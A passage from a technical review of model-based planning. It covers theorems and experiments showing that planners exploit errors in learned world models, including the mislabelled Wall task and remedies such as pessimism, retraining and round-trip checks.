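The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose the real value increases at a rate of 1 with the probability of action A and does not depend on the probability of action B. The model is right about A but predicts that the value increases at a rate of 0.01 with the probability of B. Raising the probability of A by 0.001 and lowering that of B by 0.2 then increases the real value by 0.001 but changes the predicted value by 0.001 − 0.002 = −0.001, so the new policy is better in reality but worse according to the model. A combination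 like this exists unless the real and predicted values always rise and fall together. If they do so throughout even a small region of policies, the mathematical form of the value function ensures that they give the same ranking everywhere.

The inversion in this example is only 0.001. The theorem sets no minimum size for an inversion, and it does not imply that the planner chooses badly. If the mail robot's model had swapped the order of two detours of 60 and 61 metres but scored the door route correctly, the model would be exploitable, but the robot would still use the door. Among policies within a given margin of the best, an inversion can reduce performance by at most that margin. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect ranking is not a realistic safety standard, but it gives no reason to expect large losses from a particular model.

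The definition copies one that Skalse, Howe and colleagues proposed for reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and they proved that almost every pair of reward functions is hackable on rich policy sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives both results from one theorem about value functions. It also shows that any case of exploitation can be restated as reward hacking in the same world, but the reverse is not always possible. For example, if neither rewards nor policies depend on the state, errors about transitions make no difference, but an error in the reward function still can.

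The parallel does not hold for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any reward function and almost any finite set, a different reward function exists that is neither hackable nor trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to their theorem and shows that world models have no such guarantee. The paper's counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible world model ranks correctly, so the guarantee fails only because no model can produce a different ranking. A sufficiently accurate model is still safe on a finite set, in the paper's sense, because it cannot reverse the order of any pair of policies if its error on every policy is less than half the smallest real difference between two policies of unequal value.

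### How far ahead is safe?

Because small inversions may not matter, the same paper defines a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if two policies rank in opposite orders under the model and in the world, by more than ε each time. The tight form of the simulation lemma then yields a safe horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, a known reward function and a largest transition error of δ, no model is ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is at most

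H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

Suppose the tolerance is 1, the most that a single step can earn. With a model error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. With an error of 0.0001, the square root is 200 and the safe horizon is 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. A quick, conservative estimate is √(ε/δ), which gives 10 and 100 steps here.

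The formula is exact in the sense that some model reaches it. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step while upright and nothing after a fall. One gait never leads to a fall and the other has a 1% chance of one at each step, but the model swaps the two. Its predicted probabilities are never off by more than 0.01. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe gait is worth 11 and the risky one 10, and the model reverses these values. At a horizon of 101, the real values are 101 and 50.5, so a planner that uses the model chooses the risky gait and loses half the reward. A small error in the same direction at every step is enough to cause this loss, even if the search never finds a rare blind spot in the model.

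Most models have smaller inversions than the formula allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares a few models in a task with three states and an effective horizon of 10. A model with an error of 0.64 had a largest inversion of 4.35, against a limit of 8.52. Another had a larger error, 0.81, but its largest inversion was only 0.66. A third, with an error of 0.14, had no inversions, although the formula allowed one of up to 5.58. Two models with similar worst-case errors can therefore differ greatly in how much they mislead a planner. The paper found the two exploitable models by searching through random ones, so their inversions may not be typical in size.

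The planner can lose more than the tolerance ε. Within the safe horizon, the model's estimate of each policy's value may be off by up to ε. If the estimate is too low for the best policy and too high for another, the planner could choose the worse one and lose up to 2ε. The formula also uses the worst-case error, as the simulation lemma does. For a model with a complete blind spot, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε, or two steps in this example. The mail robot could hardly plan at all under this rule, although its model is right nearly everywhere.

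### Which policies the data must cover

Offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more, has results that need no worst-case limit on the model's error. They rest on coverage, or how well the data include the states and actions that a given policy would produce. Let u(π) be the uncertainty about policy π, defined as a limit that the model's error on π exceeds only with small probability. A naive planner takes the model at face value. Buckman and colleagues prove that its loss is at most

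u(b) + the largest u(π) of any policy.

A pessimistic planner lowers each policy's score by α · u(π), where α lies between 0 and 1. Its loss is at most

(1 + α) · u(b) + (1 − α) · the largest u(π) of any policy.

At α = 1, the bound no longer depends on policies other than b. Suppose the uncertainty in the office building is 5 metres for the door route, which staff use daily, and 190 metres for the panel route, the least certain of all. The bound is 5 + 190 = 195 metres for a naive planner and 2 × 5 = 10 metres for a fully pessimistic one. The pessimistic planner scores the door route at −40 − 5 = −45 and the panel route at −10 − 190 = −200, so it chooses the door route.

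In the example with 1,000 actions, a pessimistic planner could replace each estimated success rate with a cautious lower limit. With a one-in-a-million chance of error for each action, a standard formula gives a limit of about 96% for the first action and below zero for an action with a single trial. The pessimistic planner then correctly picks the first action, using the same data from which the naive planner chose wrongly.

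The penalty has to be larger where the data are thinner because, as Buckman and colleagues point out, subtracting the same amount from every score would not change their ranking. They compare this penalty with a cruder one for departing from the behaviour in the dataset. The cruder penalty also prevents large overestimates, but it still lowers the score of a good policy that differs from the recorded behaviour, even with unlimited data.

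A naive planner's bound only limits how badly it can do, so it might do much better in practice, but Buckman and colleagues argue that it often won't. Most tasks have a vast number of bad policies and very few good ones, and datasets cover only a small fraction of them. Some policies whose value is uncertain will therefore look excellent by chance, and a policy picked from among these will probably be bad. In the Atari video game results they cite, naive algorithms did well with very large and varied datasets but very badly with smaller or less varied ones. These results support the argument, but the argument depends on how the tasks and datasets happen to be built and is not a theorem.

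Jin and colleagues obtain a similar result for sequential tasks. Their planner works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of each action in each state. If the penalties are at least as large as the model's errors everywhere, the planner's loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. For tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, they derive a suitable penalty from the data. If the data cover the best policy, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes. They also prove that no method can do much better in such tasks, because some uncertainty about the best policy always remains.

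Pessimism therefore makes the overrating harmless, but only if someone knows how wrong the model could be. Missing data is a fairly easy case, since a count would show that nobody has driven the robot at the panel. A harder case is a model of the wrong form, like the one in the previous section that recommended the maximum dose despite unlimited data. Its estimated uncertainty can be close to zero where its error is large, and the guarantee then fails. For neural networks, engineers often estimate uncertainty by training several models and measuring how much they disagree. Buckman and colleagues note that this method lacks a good theoretical basis. Even when pessimism works, it can rule out good plans. If the building has a real short cut that staff never use, the robot will avoid it as firmly as it avoids the glass.

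### Retraining on the planner's own behaviour

If the system can collect more data, it can obtain them from the policies that the planner actually chooses. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first work out what happens without this step. Let d be the average share of probability that the model misplaces on its training data. For any policy, let the mismatch factor be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often the policy visits them and how often the data do. With costs between 0 and 1 per step and a planner that solves its model perfectly, the chosen policy costs more than any other policy by at most

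(mismatch of the chosen policy + mismatch of the other policy) · h · (h − 1) · d.

This bound replaces the simulation lemma's worst-case error with an average error multiplied by the mismatch. Suppose the robot's model is wrong only at the panel, where one in 100,000 recorded steps occurs, so that d is 1/100,000. If the chosen policy spends a tenth of its steps pushing against the glass, its mismatch factor is 10,000 and the product of the two is 0.1, so the error's rarity in the data gives no protection. If the data contain no steps at the panel, the mismatch is infinite and so is the bound. Ross and Bagnell expect large mismatches to be common in practice, since a model that underestimates the cost of a rarely visited region leads the planner to go there.

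Their remedy extends Dataset Aggregation (DAgger). The system plans with its current model and runs the resulting policy in the real world. Half of the new data come from this policy and half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations. The system adds them to all the earlier data, refits the model, plans again and repeats. The bound then no longer includes the chosen policy's mismatch. It depends only on the mismatch of the comparison policy, which is small if the exploration data resemble good behaviour, and on the lowest average error any available model could achieve on the combined data. So either the method finds a good policy, or no model of the chosen kind fits the combined data and the engineers need a better kind. Without retraining, a model can fit its data well and still lead to a poor policy.

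Control engineers already worked in a similar way, as Ross and Bagnell acknowledge, but often used expert data only at the start. The even split between expert data and the planner's own data matters when no available model is exactly right. Without it, the planner's data can outweigh the demonstrations, and the refitted model may be accurate for the planner's poor behaviour but inaccurate for good behaviour. In tests on a simulated helicopter, the version that used expert data only at the start improved at first and then stalled. In the hovering task, a model trained on a single batch of data worked well with only one of three sources of exploration data, while DAgger worked well with all three.

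The guarantee applies to the best policy from all the rounds, or to a random choice among them, so it allows early rounds to go badly. The mail robot has to run into the glass, probably more than once, before its data show that the panel is solid. A large enough pessimism penalty could prevent the first collision, whereas retraining can only prevent later ones.

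## Experiments that let the planner search longer

The theorems only bound how much a planner can lose by using a wrong model. The test from the first section directly measures how much real planners lose, by keeping the model fixed while the search budget grows.

### Executing the plan after every round

Tian and colleagues ran this experiment on DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWM (from *LeWorldModel*, 2026), three world models that other groups had released. In each, an encoder network turns images into lists of features, and the world model predicts the features after each block of five actions. The planner looks for actions that minimize the distance between the predicted final features and those of a goal image. This distance is the plan's predicted cost.

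Tian and colleagues ran CEM for its usual 30 rounds of 300 candidates. After each round, they executed its current plan in a simulator, always from the same starting state, and measured the plan's true cost, which is the same distance calculated from the image the simulator actually reached.

In the Wall task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. With DINO-WM, the success rate over 148 problems peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60. The median predicted cost kept falling as the search went on, but the median true cost rose after round 11. The worked example with one bad plan in 10,000 shows the same pattern.

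The decline was much smaller with LeWM. On Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, success fell from a peak of 68% to 64%. On TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms, it fell from 80% to 77%. Each drop is fewer than ten problems out of 200.

### Thirteen combinations of model, task and planner

Tian and colleagues then calculated the adversarial rate for thirteen combinations. Some use a second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages its candidates, weighting those with a lower predicted cost more heavily. The added tasks are PushT (pushing a T-shaped block), PointMaze (steering through a maze) and Reacher (moving a jointed arm to a target).

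| Task | Planner and world model | Adversarial rate | Failed by the final plan, out of those solved after some round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
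| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| PushT | CEM with LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM with JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| TwoRoom | CEM with LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI with LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PointMaze | CEM with DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Seven combinations have rates of 14% or more, and the other six have rates of 8% or less. The high rates occur with both planners and all three models, but they depend heavily on the task. All four combinations on Wall have high rates, as do both on Cube and the one on Reacher.

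The adversarial rate can also exaggerate the harm. On Wall, CEM with DINO-WM solved 122 problems after at least one round, but at most about 83 after any single round. By round 30 it had lost 64 of the 122, although the number solved was only about 25 below its peak. A plan that ends at the edge of the goal may succeed after one round and fail after the next without any general decline, and that problem then counts as lost. A rate of a few per cent could consist entirely of such cases. The fall in the success rate is better evidence that longer search does harm, and it is large only on Wall.

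All these figures come from one preprint, and some rest on few problems. For JEPA-WM with CEM on Wall, 15 failures out of 104 are consistent with a true failure rate of about 9% to 22%. The tasks are also simple and simulated. An agent that fails only misses its goal, so the experiment measures how often plans fail but not how badly. It can't show how common such plans would be for a robot in a real building, where the model might be wrong in more situations but the surroundings would also limit which plans the robot could carry out.

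### Errors that the search selects

Perhaps the plans fail because they contain actions that were absent from the model's training data. If so, the model might be wrong about any plan with such actions, whether or not a search had picked it.

If the simplest version of this explanation were right, keeping actions within the range of the training data would solve the problem. Tian and colleagues tested this by clipping every sampled action to that range. On Wall, the adversarial rate for CEM with DINO-WM fell from 52% to 37%, so out-of-range actions account for part of the effect. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were out of range before clipping, and the rate stayed at 16%. There, the planner had combined individually ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts. The sequence as a whole may still be unlike those in the training data, so this result doesn't rule out every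 form of the explanation.

If unfamiliarity were the cause, a measure of it should also separate the failing plans from the successful ones. Tian and colleagues tested several scores on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier round. They report the probability that a score rates a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

- The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube.
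- The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example reached 0.47 and 0.46.
- The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.
- The share of planned actions outside the training range reached 0.63 and 0.56.

The predicted endings of the failing plans looked normal. On Wall, all but one were as close to the training data as a real image is, and on Cube 95% were. The planner had searched for actions that appear to reach the goal, so a monitor that checks only the predictions has little evidence that a plan will fail.

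Tian and colleagues measured this more directly by executing 50 candidates from a single round on Wall and comparing their predicted and true costs. At round 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% of the predicted difference, but by round 20 it was only 44%. By then the search has discarded the clearly bad plans, and the differences in predicted cost among the remaining ones are mostly model error.

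This shows that the planner increasingly selects for error, but it doesn't fully explain why success falls. If 44% of a difference in score is real, the candidates with lower predicted costs are still better on average. That resembles the example with normal errors, in which search still finds better plans, though they are not as good as predicted. The relation may be reversed on some problems, which the average would hide. CEM's final plan, which is the mean of many candidates, may also be worse than the candidates themselves. The published averages don't show which of these happened.

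### More rounds, more candidates and second attempts

A planner can use a larger search budget for more rounds or for more candidates in each round. The two had different effects on Wall with DINO-WM:

| Candidates per round | Rounds | Total scored | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 9,000 | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| 300 | 60 | 18,000 | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| 900 | 30 | 27,000 | 45% | 59% | 76% |

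Tripling the number of candidates per round made no significant difference, although the planner scored more plans than it did when the number of rounds was doubled. The total number of plans scored therefore predicts the harm poorly. This is probably because each additional round starts from the plans that the model overrated in the previous round and moves further in the same direction, whereas adding candidates to a round gives the planner more alternatives to compare with those plans.

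*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) gives stronger evidence for search. It finds that a wider search with DINO-WM and JEPA-WM raises success without changing how plans are scored. When the search was small, the top-scored final candidate did far better than a random one, but with the released settings, which score 9,000 sequences, the two succeeded at similar rates. These results are consistent with search helping a great deal at first and gaining little from its last choices. They don't conflict with the decline on Wall, which begins only after about ten rounds.

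In the same paper, replanning also greatly increased JEPA-WM's success rate with a small search budget. Compared with planning only once, it raised the rate from 27.1% to 54.9% on Wall, from 61.8% to 89.6% on PointMaze, and from 12.5% to 36.1% on Push-T. When replanning with the small budget, the planner scored 1,920 sequences per episode, far fewer than it scored for a single plan with the released settings.

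Tian and colleagues found the largest effect of replanning on Wall, where DINO-WM's success rate rose from 39% to 88%. Part of this gain came from shorter searches, because the standard procedure for that task stops each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline begins. The first plan alone solved 54% of the problems, and the second plan raised the success rate to 88%. Replanning raised success only from 64% to 70% on Cube and from 77% to 85% on TwoRoom. It helps only if the agent can try again after a failure, as it can when it ends up on the wrong side of a wall.

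### Mislabelled positions behind the Wall failures

A mistake in the data caused the Wall failures. Each training example contains an image and a stored position for the agent. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicts that an action changes the agent's position by half as much as it really does. The plans that fail use actions that are too large, so the agent goes much further than predicted.

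The model's validation loss was normal, presumably because the validation data contained the same contradiction and a model that reproduced it would score well. Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the released model further. Its adversarial rate under CEM fell from 52% to 5%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 82%. On a set of 50 problems, further training with the original labels reached only 42% success, compared with 84% with corrected labels, so the improvement came from the corrections rather than the additional training.

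They also tried repairs that leave the wrong labels in place. Their own method, the round-trip check, uses a small extra network that takes two successive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions leading from one to the other. It estimates only the sum because many different sequences of five actions connect the same two states. Suppose the planned actions add up to 10, but actions adding up to 5 would normally take the agent from the first predicted state to the second. The network estimates 5, and the planner adds a penalty for the mismatch to the plan's cost.

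| Change on Wall (DINO-WM with CEM) | Success of the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 52% |
| Clip actions to the training range | 52% | 37% |
| Stop the search early | 56% | not reported |
| Penalise disagreement among five predictors | 61% | not reported |
| Penalise mismatches in single actions | 64% | not reported |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 10% |
| Correct the labels using the simulator | 82% | 5% |
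| Correct the labels using the images | 85% | 3% |

The weak result for the five predictors fits the previous section's warning about measuring uncertainty by disagreement, since models that learn from the same wrong labels tend to make the same wrong predictions. Early stopping did no better than the best round of the original search because it prevents the later losses but doesn't solve any additional problems.

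The round-trip check improved all seven combinations with high adversarial rates, five of them significantly. For MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, it raised success from 56% to 94%. It added at most 3.1% to planning time in the main experiments. The check didn't significantly help where the adversarial rate was already low, and on PushT with JEPA-WM success fell from 67% to 52%. Even with the check, success on Wall fell from 76% to 65% when Tian and colleagues doubled the number of search rounds.

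### Ordinary data error or search problem?

The case for calling this an ordinary data error is strong. The labels were wrong, and correcting them removed nearly all the harm without any change to the planner. Even without running a search, someone who executed a few ordinary actions and compared the agent's movement with the prediction would probably have noticed that the two differed by a factor of two.

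But the labels were equally wrong at rounds 11 and 30, and the planner did much better at round 11. Changing only the search also recovered most of the lost success. The model's error came from the data, and the length of the search determined how many more problems the planner failed to solve because of it. Developers would have missed the error if they had looked only at validation loss, and would have had little reason to investigate if they had looked only at the 88% success rate with replanning.

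Both descriptions therefore fit the Wall failures, but the other combinations are less clear because Tian and colleagues traced the cause only on Wall. On Reacher, where the adversarial rate is 47%, nobody has identified a labelling mistake, and the round-trip check raised success only from 37% to 41%. The TwoRoom result weakly suggests that better average accuracy is not always enough to lower the adversarial rate. Recalculating some of the model's internal statistics cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, yet its adversarial rate under CEM went from 7% to 10%. That difference comes from only a few problems, so it is weak evidence that the rate rose, but the rate did not fall despite the much lower loss.

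### Failures without any model error

A planner can also fail with a perfect model. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested this on sixteen simulated tasks with a robot arm by replacing the learned model with the simulator. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the predicted state closest to a target. With the simulator, it succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but 41% when the target was twenty steps away, compared with 40% for the learned model at that distance.

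The failures come from the score, which rewards getting closer to the target even though good plans sometimes have to move away from it first, for example when the arm moves its gripper into position before grasping an object. Good and bad candidates also get similar scores when a five-step plan can't reach the target. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) likewise attributes lower success on distant goals in TwoRoom to the planner's objective. A reproduction of LeWM reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of the three versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching the distant goals.

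This could explain some of the problems that Tian and colleagues' planners never solved, which the adversarial rate doesn't count. It doesn't explain the decline on Wall, where the predicted and true costs measure distance to the same goal image in the same way. A perfect model would have made the two costs equal, so the gap that widened between them during the search must come from errors in the model.

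### Earlier experiments with stronger optimisers

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues described planning as an adversarial attack by an agent on its own model. Their first example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. They trained a neural network on about half a million steps of normal operation, then used it to plan 30 hours of valve settings that would raise production quickly. After 10,000 rounds of optimisation, the plan changed the valve settings abruptly. When they ran the plan in the simulator, the results differed greatly from the prediction and the pressure exceeded its safety limit.

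Boney and colleagues also compared two optimisers, CEM and Adam, on the same models. Adam, the more efficient of the two, calculates how a small change in each action would affect the predicted reward and adjusts all the actions accordingly. In cart-pole, which has only one control, neither optimiser exploited the model. In half-cheetah, a running task with six joints to control, Adam found plans with a high predicted reward and a much lower real one. CEM did so to a lesser degree. When Adam was used to control the cheetah throughout an episode, it failed completely.

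Their remedy was a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from recorded sequences of states and actions. If the network changes a planned sequence a lot, the sequence is probably unlike the recorded ones, and the planner lowers its score. In half-cheetah, this penalty made Adam usable, with an average return of 12,796, and raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967. The gain for CEM is smaller than the spread of about 3,000 between runs, which covered five episodes with each of three models. The penalty also discourages exploration. When the researchers used it throughout training, performance stopped improving after about ten episodes.

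Like the round-trip check, this penalty uses a plan's actions together with its predicted states. The novelty scores that failed on Wall and Cube used only the predicted states, which may be why they did worse.

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compared planning with learned models to planning with the simulator itself. The planner rarely overestimated its future reward when it used the simulator, but often did when it used learned models. With learned models, the most common difference between predicted and actual reward was still close to zero on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, controlling a humanoid body, the planner overestimated its reward at nearly every step and found actions that, according to the model, would make the humanoid float in the air.

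Lutter and colleagues' clearest example of selection comes from a task in which the agent has to catch a ball in a cup. For recorded actions, the model correctly predicted that the ball would bounce off the cup. During planning, however, the search found actions for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through the bottom. The model had learned about the collision, and ordinary tests would have confirmed this, but it was wrong for some nearby actions. They showed this failure in videos but didn't measure how often it happened.

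They also found that average prediction error was a poor guide to planning performance. In the ball-and-cup task, the planner earned a high reward with a model that predicted in coarse time steps and failed with models that used finer steps, even though the coarse model's error was about ten times as large. Training models to predict further ahead kept reducing their error on the test data, but beyond a certain point planners earned less reward with them on two tasks. Combining several models increased the reward, but the researchers concluded that this was not enough to stop planners from exploiting model errors.

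Lutter and colleagues didn't vary the length of the search. Their planner ran one round of 200 to 500 candidates per plan, which suggests that a planner doesn't always need a long search to exploit model errors. But it planned up to 100 times per simulated second, and Boney and colleagues point out that replanning can prolong a search. If each new search starts from the previous plan, the planner keeps refining the same actions over many steps. Replanning then corrects some errors with new observations but also gives the planner more time to exploit others.

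### Recent results from other planners

Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, argue that errors found by optimisation are distinct from ordinary prediction error, because a model that is accurate on average may still be inaccurate on the plans a search selects. Their example uses LeWM on one PushT problem. CEM found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, below the 4.75 predicted for an expert's actions, but the plan's largest action was 2.32 times as large as the expert's largest. The plan therefore went outside the demonstrated behaviour, but the example doesn't show that it failed. Tian and colleagues found an adversarial rate of only 8% for the same model, task and planner.

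A test of optimiser settings in the same paper is more relevant to longer search. Pham and Bera's planner starts from actions suggested by a network trained on expert data and refines them using gradients. Its average success over four tasks was 94.0% with five refinement steps, 96.5% with ten and 91.0% with twenty. Most of the drop between ten and twenty steps came from Reacher, where success rose from 88% to 92% and then fell to 78%. With 50 trials per task, that fall is only about two standard errors, but Reacher also had the highest adversarial rate of any task except Wall.

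*Dream-MPC*, which found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns, used a planner that hardly searches. It takes five candidate plans from a trained policy, improves each once and looks 15 steps ahead, which requires 75 predictions from the world model per decision. A CEM planner in the same comparison makes 120,000. The paper attributes the small gaps to short predictions and replanning, but the small search budget is another plausible reason, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. On other tasks, more rounds of improvement or a longer horizon sometimes lowered the planner's performance, which the researchers think may result from errors in the model.

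## Experiments that change the data, the model or the planner

If the errors a search finds are ordinary inaccuracy, ordinary remedies such as more data, better training or a more cautious planner should remove them. On Wall, correcting the labels nearly did. When CEM searched the corrected model again for its full 30 rounds, the adversarial rate was only 5%. The evidence for most other remedies is harder to interpret, because success can rise for several reasons. The model may have become more accurate everywhere, or mainly on the plans the planner favours, or it may be as wrong as before but the planner is less likely to find the errors. A good experiment would therefore measure the model's error on both ordinary data and the planner's plans, then let the planner search the repaired model again.

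### Retraining on the planner's own plans

Developers can execute the planner's plans, record what happens and retrain the model on the results, as in Ross and Bagnell's method. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this, called Online World Modeling, on DINO-WM.

Their planner starts from random actions and reduces the predicted distance to the goal with 100 steps of Adam, the gradient method that Boney and colleagues compared with CEM. On 50 PointMaze problems, the predicted distance fell steadily during the search, but the true distance hardly fell. With CEM, the two distances stayed close. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that CEM is more robust to model error. This fits the 0% adversarial rate that Tian and colleagues found for CEM with DINO-WM on PointMaze, but not the 52% they found on Wall.

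One round of Online World Modeling has four steps:

1. Take a recorded trajectory and use its first and last states as the start and the goal.
2. Plan a route between them with the current model.
3. Execute the plan in a simulator and turn the resulting images into features.
4. Train the model to predict what actually happened.

The planner uses the updated model in the next round, so the new data should cover whatever errors it finds next. Agrawal and colleagues collected 6,000 trajectories in this way on PushT, 500 on PointMaze and 1,920 on Wall. The table gives the share of 50 problems that the agent solved with replanning. It includes their second method, Adversarial World Modeling, which needs no simulator.

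| Task | Gradient planner, unmodified model | Gradient planner, Online World Modeling | Gradient planner, Adversarial World Modeling | CEM, unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | not tested | 76% | 66% |

Retraining the model on the planner's plans made no difference on PushT or Wall. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data is not necessarily the cause of the failures and that more data alone will not make gradient planning work.

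But the PointMaze result doesn't fit this conclusion well, because success rose by 20 percentage points, or ten problems, even though the gap between predicted and true distance did not shrink. The negative results also come from a single pass over the new data. In the paper's algorithm listing, the model trains only on the new trajectories, without the older data and separate exploration data that Ross and Bagnell's method includes. On Wall, the original model also learned from the same released dataset in which Tian and colleagues later found the contradictory positions. New trajectories could correct that error only if they recorded positions consistently with the images.

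### Training on inputs that raise the model's loss

Adversarial World Modeling takes a recorded step and looks for a small change to the inputs that makes the model's prediction as wrong as possible. If z stands for the features of the current image, a for the action, z′ for the recorded next features and f for the model, the training loss is

‖ f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′ ‖²,

where the changes δ_z and δ_a are the worst the method can find within a fixed size limit. It finds them cheaply, with one calculation of the direction in which each input should move to increase the loss.

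Suppose a recorded step took the mail robot from 3.0 to 3.5 metres along a corridor. The method might shift the starting point to 3.02 metres, because this makes the prediction worst, and still train the model to predict 3.5. The model learns to react less sharply to small changes in its inputs. But the method adds no new observations, so it cannot teach the model that a glass panel is solid.

The gradient planner did much better with the resulting models, matching or beating CEM on all four tasks in the table in about a tenth of the time. On a rope task scored by how closely the rope's final shape matches the goal, its score rose from 17.7 to 39.5 out of 100, the same as CEM's. The method also raised LeWM's success rate from 72% to 82% on PushT and from 74% to 80% on Wall. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the gains to a smoother relation between actions and predicted cost, with fewer misleading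 low points where a gradient search can end. The gap between predicted and true distance also shrank.

Another experiment in the paper raises doubts about this explanation. On Wall, the researchers varied the size limits and saw no consistent effect on success, except that large changes to the image features could lower it. One of the limits was zero, which reduces the method to further training on the original trajectories. Taken at face value, this means further training alone could account for much of the gain on Wall. Stronger attacks with two or three steps did not help there either. The comparison with Online World Modeling is also uneven, since the adversarial version trained on 20,000 trajectories on PushT and 2,000 on PointMaze. On Wall, both used 1,920 trajectories, but the adversarial version went through them twice.

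The planner ran new searches on the retrained models, so the gains are not limited to plans the models had been trained on. But it used its usual search budget and made up to ten plans per problem. A longer search would be a stricter test. Executing only one plan per problem would also be stricter, because replanning can hide many failures.

The unmodified model has the same average error in the first and last columns of the table, yet the agent solved 42% of the Reacher problems with the gradient planner and 66% with CEM. The two planners used slightly different scoring, because the gradient planner also counted how close intermediate states came to the goal, but average error alone still cannot explain the difference.

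*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) trains a model to predict what followed the recorded action and to compare that action's consequences with those of other actions, as a planner does. According to the paper, planning improved with LeWM and with a second model, and the real error of the executed plans fell. This suggests that models trained only on recorded outcomes compare actions less well than they could.

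### Asking which prediction looks more realistic

RENEW, the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, repairs a world model without executing any plans. It trains three versions of the model and measures how much their predictions differ in each state. It then starts more often from states where they differ most, picks an action at random and has the model generate two possible next states. A labeller says which is more realistic. If the model gives the two states probabilities p(A) and p(B), RENEW takes

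p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

as the model's estimate of the chance that the labeller prefers A, and adjusts the model to make the actual answers more likely. Suppose the mail robot's model gives a 90% chance of passing through the panel and a 10% chance of stopping at it. It then expects the labeller to prefer stopping only 10% of the time, so the labeller's actual answer leads to a large correction. After each round, RENEW measures the disagreement again and directs the next questions accordingly.

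In the main test, each version of the model first learned a maze from 500 recorded steps. Bhamidipaty and colleagues then gave it 1,600 labels, either starting from states chosen uniformly at random or using RENEW. The table shows the share of steps that the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze | Before repair | Uniform questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
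| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

RENEW is ahead in every maze, though the confidence intervals overlap in the two larger ones. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, uniform questions made the model worse, while RENEW improved it. The researchers think that uniform questions can overwrite predictions that were already right. But in two simple control tasks with continuous states, uniform questions gave more accurate models than RENEW did when each question compared two candidates. Disagreement between models is probably a poorer guide to error in such tasks.

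The model's average error fell, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues ran no planner on the repaired models, so these results don't show whether a planner would exploit them less. A 20 × 20 maze has up to 1,600 combinations of cell and move, so an accuracy of 94.9% could leave about 80 wrong predictions. If one of them opens a false passage on the way to the goal, a planner may well find it.

The labels also came from a program that knew the true outcome, whereas real people would make mistakes. Each preference carries little information. When the researchers trained models from scratch, they used a million preferences to match or beat a model trained on 1,000 recorded steps. RENEW therefore makes most sense for repairing an already fairly good model when further trials would be dangerous.

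### Does it matter where the new data come from?

If the errors a planner's search finds are a distinct problem, data from the planner's own plans should help more than the same amount of data from elsewhere. RENEW comes closest to testing this, because it compares targeted and uniform questions with equal numbers of labels. But it targets states where models disagree, while a planner seeks states with high predicted scores, where all the models may make the same mistake.

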